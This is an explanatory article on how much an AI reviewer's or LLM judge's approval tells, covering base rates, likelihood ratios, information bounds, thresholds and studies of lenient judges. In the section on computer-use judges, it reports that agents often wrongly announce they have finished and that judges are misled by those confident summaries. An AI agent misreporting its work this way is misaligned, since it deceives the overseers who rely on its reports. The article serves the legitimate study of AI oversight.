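# How often an AI reviewer should approve for its approval to carry information

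## What an approval tells, and how the approval rate limits it

An AI reviewer is a system that reads a piece of work, such as a change to a program, a scientific paper or another model's answer, and approves or rejects it. The reviewer is usually an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to grade or approve an output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations use such reviewers largely out of necessity, because people cannot check work as fast as generative systems produce it. Whoever receives the approved work must decide how far the verdict should change their mind, as a physician does with a laboratory result. Research in diagnostic testing, signal detection and information theory answered this question in general form decades ago, and the answer applies to AI reviewers almost unchanged.

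An example pool contains 100 items, 70 sound and 30 faulty. Reviewer X approves 95. Even if these include all 70 sound items, the other 25 are faulty, so at most 74% of the approved items are sound. An item picked at random has a 70% chance of being sound. Reviewer Y approves 70 items, the same as the number of sound ones, but picks them at random, so on average 49 of them (70%) are sound. Reviewer Z also approves 70 items, and 63 of them (90%) are sound.

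X approves so often that its approvals couldn't be informative, however skilled it was. Y approves as often as a perfect reviewer would, but its approvals carry no information. Anyone who saw only the approval rates would judge Y and Z to be equally good.

### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

The base rate is the share of items in the pool that are sound before any review, here 70%. The fault rate is the remaining 30%. The approval rate is the share of all items that the reviewer approves. Measuring the reviewer's skill requires two other rates. The true approval rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer approves, which for Z is 63 of 70, or 90%. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects or flags, which for Z is 23 of 30, or 77%. Rejecting a sound item is a false rejection, and approving a faulty one is a false approval. Some reviewers write comments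 instead of verdicts, and a comment on a fault that does not exist is a false alarm.

The likelihood ratio of an approval is the true approval rate divided by the false approval rate. For Z it is 0.90 / 0.233, or about 3.9. An approval multiplies the odds that an item is sound by this ratio. The pool starts at odds of 7 to 3, so an approval raises them to 9 to 1, which is the 90% in the example.

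| Reviewer | Approves | Sound among approved | True approval rate | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, at best | 95 | 74% | 100% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Y, on average | 70 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Z | 70 | 90% | 90% | 77% | 3.9 |

The clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* defines the ratio in the same way for medical tests and points out that it does not depend on how common the disease is. However, the reader's conclusion also depends on how common sound items were to begin with. The same approval from Z makes an item 79% likely to be sound in a pool where half the items are sound, and 98.7% likely where 95% are.

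This portability assumes that only the mix of the two classes changes from pool to pool, while the items within each class look as they did before. Elkan (2001) states this assumption explicitly in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In practice, a pool with fewer faults may well contain subtler ones, since the obvious faults are removed first, and the catch rate measured on the old pool would then be too high for the new one. The measurement also needs items whose true status has been established independently. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that when a test's result helps to settle what counts as the truth, its measured accuracy comes out too high.

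Papers use the term "false positive" in two opposite senses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that plants errors in real papers, a false positive is an issue that the reviewer wrongly raises on a clean paper. Chen and colleagues also treat rejection as the positive result, and *Catching One in Five* (2026), on an LLM judge of transaction agents, counts a flagged defect as positive. If a paper instead treats "correct" as the positive class, its false positives are faulty items that the reviewer approved. Two sources use opposite senses for the same well-known set of German loan applications. In Elkan's layout, a false positive is a loan to a customer who defaults. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, treats "bad credit" as the positive class, so its false positive is a good customer whom the bank turns away. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" swap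 meanings in the same way. The terms "false approval" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion because they state which decision was wrong.

### The approval-rate equation

Write p for the base rate, s for the true approval rate and c for the catch rate. Approvals come from two places. Sound items make up a share p of the pool and the reviewer approves a share s of them. Faulty items make up 1 − p and the reviewer lets through 1 − c of them. The approval rate a is the sum:

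a = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

This gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.70 for Z and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.70 for Y. Very different pairs of error rates can therefore produce the same approval rate.

The first term is the share of all items that are both sound and approved, so the probability that an approved item is sound is p·s / a. Since s cannot exceed 1, that probability cannot exceed p / a. This limit is below 1 when a is larger than p, meaning that the reviewer approves more items than there are sound ones. With a base rate of 70%, at most 87.5% of approved items can be sound if the approval rate is 80%, and at most about 71% if it is 99%. Calculating the limit requires only the reviewer's approval rate and a defensible estimate of the base rate, not labelled verdicts or access to the reviewer.

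When the approval rate is below the base rate of sound items, every approval can be correct, but some rejections must be wrong. If 70 of 100 items are sound and a reviewer approves 40, it must reject at least 30 sound ones, so at least half of its 60 rejections are wrong.

One can also run the equation backwards and ask what an approval rate shows about the pool. Solved for the base rate, it reads

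p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. The denominator is Youden's J, the true approval rate minus the false approval rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the base rate changes, the approval rate changes by J times that amount. Z has a J of 0.67, so a ten-point fall in the base rate lowers its approval rate by 6.7 points. X has a J of at most 0.17, so the same fall lowers its approval rate by at most 1.7 points, too little to notice in a modest sample. Y has a J of zero, so it approves 70% whatever the pool contains.

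Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the measured rates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds the correction unstable for weak judges. The judge in *Catching One in Five* caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns that humans found. If such a judge flags 10% of items, the corrected estimate of the fault rate can be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact catch rate and on how often the judge flags sound items. If it flags nothing, the correction can't show whether the items have no faults or the judge missed them all. Telling these apart requires independent labels, which in practice come from humans.

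### How many bits a verdict can carry

The likelihood ratio describes one verdict at a time. Calculating what a reviewer contributes on average, across approvals and rejections, requires a measure of uncertainty. Claude Shannon introduced one in 1948, in the paper that founded information theory, and *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* traces its later use in assessing diagnostic tests.

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) defines mutual information in terms of surprise. The surprise at an event of probability x is −log₂ x bits, which is one bit for a fair coin landing heads and zero for a certain event. Entropy is the expected surprise, and it measures uncertainty before the verdict is known. For an item from the pool of 100 it is 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the average amount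 by which learning the verdict reduces that uncertainty. Z's verdicts remove 0.32 of the 0.88 bits, X's remove at most 0.09, and Y's remove none.

Mutual information is symmetric. On average the verdict reveals as much about the soundness of the item as the soundness would reveal about the verdict. It follows that

mutual information = H(verdict) − H(verdict, given soundness) ≤ H(verdict)

where H stands for entropy. In plain words, if one could have guessed the verdict in advance, hearing it cannot teach much. The entropy of the verdict depends on the approval rate alone:

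H(a) = −a·log₂ a − (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

The limit is one full bit at an approval rate of 50%, 0.88 at 70%, about 0.29 at 95% and 0.08 at 99%. A reviewer that approves 99 items in 100 delivers less than a tenth of a bit per item, however good it is. X falls short of the limit for its approval rate, because reaching it would require judging every item correctly, and a reviewer that approves 95 items in a pool with 30 faulty ones cannot do that.

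A reviewer with a high approval rate can still be informative. Suppose 1,900 items in a pool of 2,000 are sound, and a reviewer approves 99% of the sound items and catches 90% of the faulty ones. It approves 1,881 sound items and 10 faulty ones, an approval rate of 94.6%, practically the same as X's. But here only about one in 190 approved items is faulty, compared with one in 20 before the review. The verdicts remove 0.21 of the initial 0.29 bits of uncertainty, or nearly three quarters. Z's verdicts remove little more than a third, even though its approval rate is lower, at 70%.

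More than three quarters of that information comes from the 109 rejections, about one verdict in 18, so a reader who sees only the approved items misses most of it. In this pool, a rejection raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 83%, while an approval raises the probability of soundness from 95% to 99.5%, a useful change but a small one in bits.

A test can be useful even if it provides few bits of information, because bits measure changes in belief and not what is at stake. Benish analyzes a study of 1,057 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot in the deep veins, of whom 18% had one. A common blood test for the condition removed an average of 0.125 of the 0.68 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient had a clot. Yet a negative result lowered the probability of a clot from 18% to 5%, which a physician would want to know.

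### Ordering and placement

So far each reviewer has had fixed error rates. Most reviewers, human or machine, could have had different ones, because they approve an item when something like a score reaches a threshold. Ordering is how well the scores rank sound items above faulty ones, and placement is where the scores sit relative to the threshold.

Swets and colleagues illustrate the separation with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so no cut-off between 10 and 40 avoids errors. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other but doesn't change the overlap. In their mammography example, a radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 cancers but falsely alarms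 50 healthy women. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of results for all thresholds. The area under the curve measures only how well the reviewer orders items. It equals the chance that, given one item from each class, the reviewer ranks the two correctly, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ordering.

Signal-detection theory offers a pair of numbers for the same purpose when only the verdicts are available. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states them for language models:

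d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. A fault counts as the signal, so H is the catch rate and FA is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. The distance between the reviewer's scores for faulty and sound work is d′, which measures how well the reviewer orders items by soundness. The criterion measures where the reviewer sets its cutoff for rejection, with positive values meaning that it is reluctant to reject. Both formulas assume that the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real scores.

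Z has a d′ of about 2.0, enough to rank a random sound item above a random faulty one 92% of the time. With the same ordering but a threshold loose enough to approve 95 items, Z would approve almost all of the 70 sound items and 25 of the 30 faulty ones, so 73.6% of its approvals would be sound and it would be equivalent to X. With a threshold strict enough to approve only 40 items, about 98% of its approvals would be sound, but it would reject 44% of the sound work. A reviewer can therefore have a poor approval rate even though it orders items very well, and in that case the problem is easy to fix by moving the threshold.

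Chen and colleagues found in an experiment that the placement of a reviewer's criterion can move without its discrimination getting worse. Five language models each reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests with several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. The recommended restaurant either met every criterion or violated exactly one, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the violation. The experimenters varied the account that came with the recommendation, from none to a detailed log of supposed checks. When the customer reviews had no label showing which restaurant they described, the detailed log raised the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected from 39% to 60%. The models caught practically every violation throughout. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, d′ did not fall (2.42 without the log, 2.66 with it), and the criterion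 moved from −0.94 to −1.59. In a pool split evenly between correct and flawed recommendations, this shift would lower the approval rate from 31% to 20%, although the recommendations and the evidence were the same.

Because the reviewers caught so many violations, d′ depends heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates, and the finding that it stays constant is less precise than two decimals suggest. The models also differed a great deal. One went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% under the most elaborate log, while two Anthropic models changed little. The remedy still depends on the kind of error. A reviewer that orders cases poorly needs to be replaced with a more capable one, but if its threshold is poorly placed, a new threshold or a change in what it sees may be enough. Labelling each customer review with its restaurant cut the false rejections of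 the three susceptible models by 21 to 32 points under that same log.

Turning a score into a verdict loses information. Benish describes a test for a disease that a fifth of people have, where the mean results for healthy and diseased people are one standard deviation apart. The full result carries 0.106 bits on average, but reducing it to positive or negative at the best possible cut-off leaves 0.071. About a third of the information is lost, which is a reason to ask an AI reviewer for its score as well as its verdict.

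### Where the threshold belongs

The right placement depends on what the errors cost. Let q be the probability that an item is sound, given everything the reviewer has seen. Let F be the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection, each measured against the right decision on the same item. Approving risks an expected cost of (1 − q)·F, and rejecting risks q·R. Approval is the cheaper choice when (1 − q)·F < q·R, which rearranges to

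q > F / (F + R)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the German loan data, a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost good customer, so the bank should lend only when repayment is more than 5/6 (83%) likely. Medicine has the same rule, in a model that goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which a physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. The two formulas are the same when R replaces B and F replaces H.

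The threshold for approval can differ from item to item. Elkan considers a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if legitimate. If it refuses, it gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. The bank should therefore approve a $50 payment only if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 77%, and a $1,000 payment only if that probability is at least 96%, so refusing a payment that is probably legitimate can be rational. By the same logic, a code reviewer should require more assurance for a change to a payment system than for a typo fix, and a single target approval rate for both would be wrong for at least one.

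All this assumes that q is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items to which the reviewer gives 80% prove sound. A reviewer can rank items well without being calibrated. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers does this, giving probabilities far too close to 0 or 1, and advises finding the working threshold empirically, on labelled cases. Another option is to train the reviewer with a proper scoring rule, under which it gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Calibration also depends on the pool of items. If 80% was correct for an item in a pool where 70% were sound, the same evidence should give 63% in a pool where only half are, because the strength of the evidence is unchanged but the starting odds are lower.

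The base rate enters the decision itself in this way. Since the final odds are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio of the evidence, the rule becomes: approve when that likelihood ratio exceeds

((1 − p) / p) × (F / R)

This is Swets and colleagues' formula for the optimal threshold, with a sound item as the condition to detect. The larger the share of sound items in the pool, the less favourable the evidence needs to be for approval. If 95% of the pool is sound and a false approval is five times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.26, so the reviewer should reject only on evidence at least 3.8 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one.

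A weak reviewer may never produce evidence that strong. If a reviewer approves 80% of sound items and catches half of the faulty ones, it does better than chance. Out of 100 items from that pool, 5 of them faulty, it rejects 21.5 on average, of which 2.5 are faulty and 19 are sound. If each false rejection counts as a loss of 1 (R) and each false approval as a loss of 5 (F), acting on its verdicts gives a total loss of 31.5, made up of 2.5 × 5 for the missed faults and 19 for the rejected sound items. Approving everything gives a loss of 5 × 5 = 25. Acting on the reviewer's rejections is better than approving everything only when a false approval is more than 7.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. By Chen and colleagues' reckoning, their models' greater tendency to reject work when given the detailed log was worthwhile only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a needless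 rejection.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a probability of disease above which a physician should treat without testing, because no likely test result would change the decision. Meehl and Rosen (1955) had argued similarly that a psychological test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that publications almost never reported base rates, so readers could not check whether a test met this standard.

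The share of correct decisions can mislead, however, when one class is rare. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which violated a policy. One judge was right 85% of the time and the other 90%. A rule that approves every response would have been right 91.7% of the time but caught no violations. The less accurate judge was the more informative one. It caught 76% of the violations, against 57% for the other judge, and only 2.5% of the responses it approved were violations, against 4.1%. Whether either judge or the approve-everything rule is best depends on F and R, which accuracy treats as equal.

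Approving everything may be the best policy, given the harm each kind of error does. But the true and false approval rates are then both 100%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the verdict has zero entropy, so the recipient learns nothing from an approval beyond the base rate. Researchers have found that LLM judges are lenient in practice, and the approval rate alone cannot show whether a lenient judge has a sensible threshold for a pool of mostly sound work or fails to detect faults.

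## Fourteen language models that approved almost all feedback on student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how lenient LLM judges were when nearly all the feedback they judged was sound. The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each corrected the programs and wrote comments on particular lines to help the students fix their mistakes. Each model then judged the comments from all fourteen models, including its own.

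Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version, the test results and the comments. It was given a worked example and instructed to find the student's mistakes, compare the program with the corrected version, and only then call each comment valid or invalid, with a short justification. These were fairly good conditions for judging, so a careless yes-or-no question can't explain the results.

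Human experts labelled the comments of six of the writers, which took about 200 person-hours for five of them. A comment was valid if it identified a real problem, suggested better code or merely explained the program. It was invalid if its suggestion was wrong or it referred to code the student had not written. Of 5,973 comments, 453 (roughly 7.5%) were invalid. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus, with the other four writers between 92.8% and 93.5%.

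Most judges had a true approval rate above 96% and a catch rate below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, had the highest catch rate of the fourteen (53.5%) and the lowest true approval rate (83.8%).

### What an approval was worth

A judge that approves 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones, given a pool of 1,000 comments of which 925 are valid, would approve 888 valid comments and 56 invalid ones, 944 in total. Only 94.0% of the approved comments would be valid, which is hardly better than the 92.5% expected from picking comments at random. This is hard to see from the approval rate alone, because 94% looks about right for such a pool, and at that rate as many as 98% of the approved comments could be valid. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 1.28, and the judge's verdicts remove 0.025 of the 0.38 bits of uncertainty about each comment.

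Gemini 2.5 Pro would approve 775 valid comments and 35 invalid ones from the same pool, so 95.7% of its approvals would be valid. It would also reject 150 valid comments and 40 invalid ones, so only 21% of its rejections would be right, against 34% for the lenient judge. It would catch 21 more invalid comments than the lenient judge but wrongly reject 113 more valid ones. Using it makes sense only if showing a student an invalid comment is more than about five times as harmful as withholding a valid one. If showing an invalid comment is less than twice as harmful, the best policy is to show every comment without using a judge.

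The lenient judge agrees with the human experts on 907 of the 1,000 comments, fewer than the 925 it would match by approving everything. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's page at the National University of Singapore, compares such lenient judging to rubber-stamping. It also warns that a model's Elo rating, based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, does not predict how well the model judges.

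Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The lenient judge's kappa is only 0.24. Newer judges have the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026. Their raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points.

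### Why a majority vote does not help

As a remedy, Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote, passing a comment if at least eight of the fourteen judges approved it. The majority caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, fewer than the single judge in the example.

The usual argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is right more often than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. On invalid comments, these judges are wrong about three times out of four, so if they decided independently, a majority would be wrong more often than a single judge. If fourteen independent judges each caught 25% of invalid comments, the chance that at least seven would flag a given invalid comment, enough to block a majority for approval, would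 be about 4%.

The actual majority did better than 4% because the judges' errors were not independent. Many judges caught the obvious faults, while all of them missed some others. If fourteen independent judges each caught 25% of invalid comments, all of them would miss a given invalid comment only 1.8% of the time. In the study, all fourteen missed the same 26% of invalid comments, and no voting rule could have caught those.

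Shared errors also limit panels whose members are usually right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a reading task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

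Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli also tried other established ways of combining votes, such as weighting judges by their accuracy. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

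### The four-vote veto

Because the judges rarely rejected anything, Jain and colleagues gave more weight to rejections. Their "minority veto" rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. This rule approved 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones. In the pool of 1,000 comments, it would approve 935, of which 94.5% would be valid, so a student would learn little more from its approval than from that of one lenient judge.

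A stricter veto, in which one vote is enough to reject a comment, would catch more of the invalid comments (74%) and let through only those that every judge missed. But the fourteen judges unanimously approved only about 58% of the valid comments, so this rule could reject as many as 42% of them.

The veto was much better at a different task, estimating what share of a writer's comments was valid. A developer choosing between models needs this figure more than a verdict on each comment. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points, estimating 75.2% for Qwen Coder Plus when the human labels gave 92.8%. The largest error across the six writers was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

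These estimates are good because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 comments, the veto wrongly approves 52 and wrongly rejects 42, so its approval rate is one point above the true share. If half the comments were invalid, the errors would not cancel, and a veto with the same error rates would approve 82% of all comments, which is 32 points too high. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four votes by comparing the results with the human labels, so the rule doesn't remove the need for labelled data.

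Missing verdicts also affected the veto less than the majority rule. About 9.7% of verdicts were unusable, mostly because a judge had garbled the required format or misquoted the comment. Under the majority rule, a missing verdict counts against the comment, since approval requires eight votes. This raised the majority rule's largest error to 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 only after the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts. The veto counts only explicit rejections, so missing verdicts made little difference to it.

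### Estimating the judges' bias by regression

A more direct approach is to measure how lenient each judge is and correct for it. Jain and colleagues wrote an equation for the approval rate of every pair of writer and judge. Fourteen writers and fourteen judges give 196 observed approval rates, which they used to estimate 42 unknowns: each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's true approval rate and catch rate. They searched numerically for the values that best reproduce the observed rates while staying close to any values established by the human labels.

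The method fails without human labels, with a largest error of 15.8 points. High approval rates could come from good writers or from lenient judges, and the search tends to result in the first explanation. Labels for one writer reduce the error to that of the best veto. With labels for five writers, the error on the sixth is 1.2 points.

The regression's error of 1.2 points is an average over six single errors, because calibrating on five of the six labelled writers leaves only one for the test, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. The writers were also very similar. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each writer would match the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression cuts that error by about half, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the comparison with the worst judge suggests.

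The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a judge's ability to spot an invalid comment may depend on the type of error and on the model that wrote the comment.

### Correcting a single judge's approval rate

With one judge and known error rates, no regression is necessary. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

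p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the lenient judge, with s = 0.96 and c = 0.25, approves 93% of a new writer's comments. The corrected share is (0.93 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.21, or about 86%. If the judge approves 95%, the corrected share is about 95%. Two points in the approval rate therefore correspond to more than nine points in quality. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were in fact nine points apart in quality, but this judge would have approved 93.2% and 95.0% of their comments, respectively, so a developer who looked only at the approval rates would have thought them about equally good.

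Lee and colleagues show that the raw approval rate overstates the true share when that share is below (1 − c) / (2 − s − c) and understates it when the share is above that value. For the lenient judge, the value is 95%. Its approval rate looked right in the original pool because the true share there happened to be close to 95%.

The correction magnifies uncertainty as well as differences. If n is the number of items the judge has reviewed, and people have labelled m₁ sound and m₀ faulty items to measure s and c, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

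[ a(1 − a)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the uncertainty in the approval rate, in s and in c. More data makes these terms smaller but doesn't change the denominator, which depends only on how well the judge separates sound items from faulty ones.

The next table applies the formula to judges that all approve 96% of valid comments but differ in catch rate. Each judge reviews 1,000 comments, of which 92.5% are valid. People label a random 200 of these comments, about 185 valid and 15 invalid, to measure the judge's error rates.

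| Catch rate | s + c − 1 | 95% margin of error in the corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | ±4 points |
| 50% | 0.46 | ±8 points |
| 25% | 0.21 | ±16 points |
| 10% | 0.06 | ±52 points |

The square root of the numerator is between 1.6 and 1.8 points in every row, so almost all of the growth comes from the division. When s + c equals 1, as for Reviewer Y, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

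For the lenient judge, the correction isn't worth making, because the 200 human labels alone would give the share of valid comments to within ±3.7 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge can do better than the people who calibrate it, assuming it can review unlimited items at no cost. If s and c are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable pool, where half the items are sound. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The small model GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

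### Less fragile estimates

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. It takes the judge's approval rate on the large pool and subtracts the amount by which the judge overrated a human-labelled sample. If the judge approved 94.4% of the sample and people approved 92.5%, the method subtracts 1.9 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this method has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples. A tuned version gives a weaker judge less weight, and with a useless judge it returns the average of the human labels.

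The disadvantage is that the labelled sample has to resemble the pool. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the two have different base rates. The correction formula remains valid in that case as long as s and c stay the same, so one could in principle calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every new writer.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests whether s and c stay the same across models. Two judges graded answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had an s + c − 1 of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the correction formula, using one set of error rates for both models, estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval that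 excluded zero. The second judge also ranked the models in the wrong order.

In mathematics, the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, but the formula still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two were practically equal. These results cast doubt on the stability assumption in Jain and colleagues' regression, which they could test on only six writers. Developers comparing two models should have people label some outputs from each.

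*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for cases with few labels. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, looks for the values of p, s and c that together make the human labels and the judge's verdicts on unlabelled items most probable. When labels are scarce, an unrestricted search can settle on implausible error rates, so the method confines s and c to ranges derived from the labelled items. For example, if the judge flagged 4 of 15 invalid comments, the method considers only catch rates between about 17% and 42%. This range is a 75% credible interval, which means that, given a uniform prior, the true rate has a 75% probability of lying inside it.

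Narrower ranges reduce the variance but are more likely to exclude the true rate. If a fixed range excludes it, more data won't remove the resulting bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, using the ranges lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, the same effect as adding roughly a tenth more human labels. Estimating the error rates separately for groups of items, sorted by the judge's confidence, lowered the error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest competing method. Most of the gain came when there were few labels.

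Shen and colleagues also found that when faults are rare, a mistake about how often the judge rejects sound items distorts the corrected share more than a mistake about its catch rate. For example, if the lenient judge approved 95% of sound items instead of 96%, the corrected share for the original pool would be 97% instead of 92.5%. When most of the work is sound, it is therefore more important to measure the approval rate for sound items precisely, even though the very low catch rate attracts attention.

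### Judges of computer use in 2026

The judges Jain and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 judges, including models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task. Each judge had to decide whether an AI agent operating a computer or phone had done what the user asked. The judge read the agent's written reasoning and actions and saw the last five screenshots. The benchmark has 1,019 agent runs, 43% of them successful. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

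Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Failed runs made up 57% of the benchmark, which explains only a small part of this imbalance. A few models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned toward rejecting instead, as do some judges of program code. The table shows four of the judges. Its last three columns follow from their error rates and the share of successful runs.

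| Judge | True approval rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Successful among approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 46% | 86% | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 42% | 83% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 59% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 74% | 59% | 1.9 |

Qwen3-VL-30B approved 74% of a pool in which 43% of runs were successful, so its approval rate alone shows it was lenient. The models that judged feedback on student programs were even more lenient, but their approval rates looked normal because so little of the feedback was invalid.

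Even the best judges did much worse on difficult cases. Sun and colleagues assembled a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 69.7% of the failures in this subset, down from 88.9% in the full set, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%.

In many of the difficult failures, the agent wrongly announced that it had finished. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points, while showing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. This makes a judge easy to mislead, because a failed run often ends with the same confident summary as a successful one.

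Voting helped no more here than it had with student feedback. A majority vote of the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best of them alone. For 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict, but voting doesn't identify which one.

Training had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on nearly 100,000 examples for which several strong judges had agreed on the verdict, then trained it further on failed runs that looked successful. Before training, the model approved 98.9% of successful runs and caught 59.9% of failures. Afterwards it approved 86.6% of successes and caught 86.0% of failures, and its overall accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. However, its ability to tell successes from failures, as measured by d′, did not improve (about 2.5 before training and 2.2 after). The gain in accuracy seems to have come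 mainly from a stricter threshold for approval.

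## Code judges that reject correct programs when asked to explain and fix

Some code judges make the opposite error and reject many correct programs. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had three language models read short Python programs and decide, without running them, whether each met its written requirement. On one benchmark, GPT-4o approved only 52% of the correct programs, and 11% when it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix. Every program they tested was correct, so the results couldn't show whether the stricter judge was better at catching faults. In 2026, Jin and Chen extended the experiment to more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program.

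The tasks came from three public benchmarks: HumanEval (164 short functions), MBPP (roughly 500 basic programming problems) and QuixBugs (40 small algorithms with known defects). Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) had made the faulty HumanEval programs for *OctoPack* by adding one bug by hand to each reference solution. In the first task, for example, they left out the call that takes an absolute value. Each faulty program runs but fails at least one of the task's tests.

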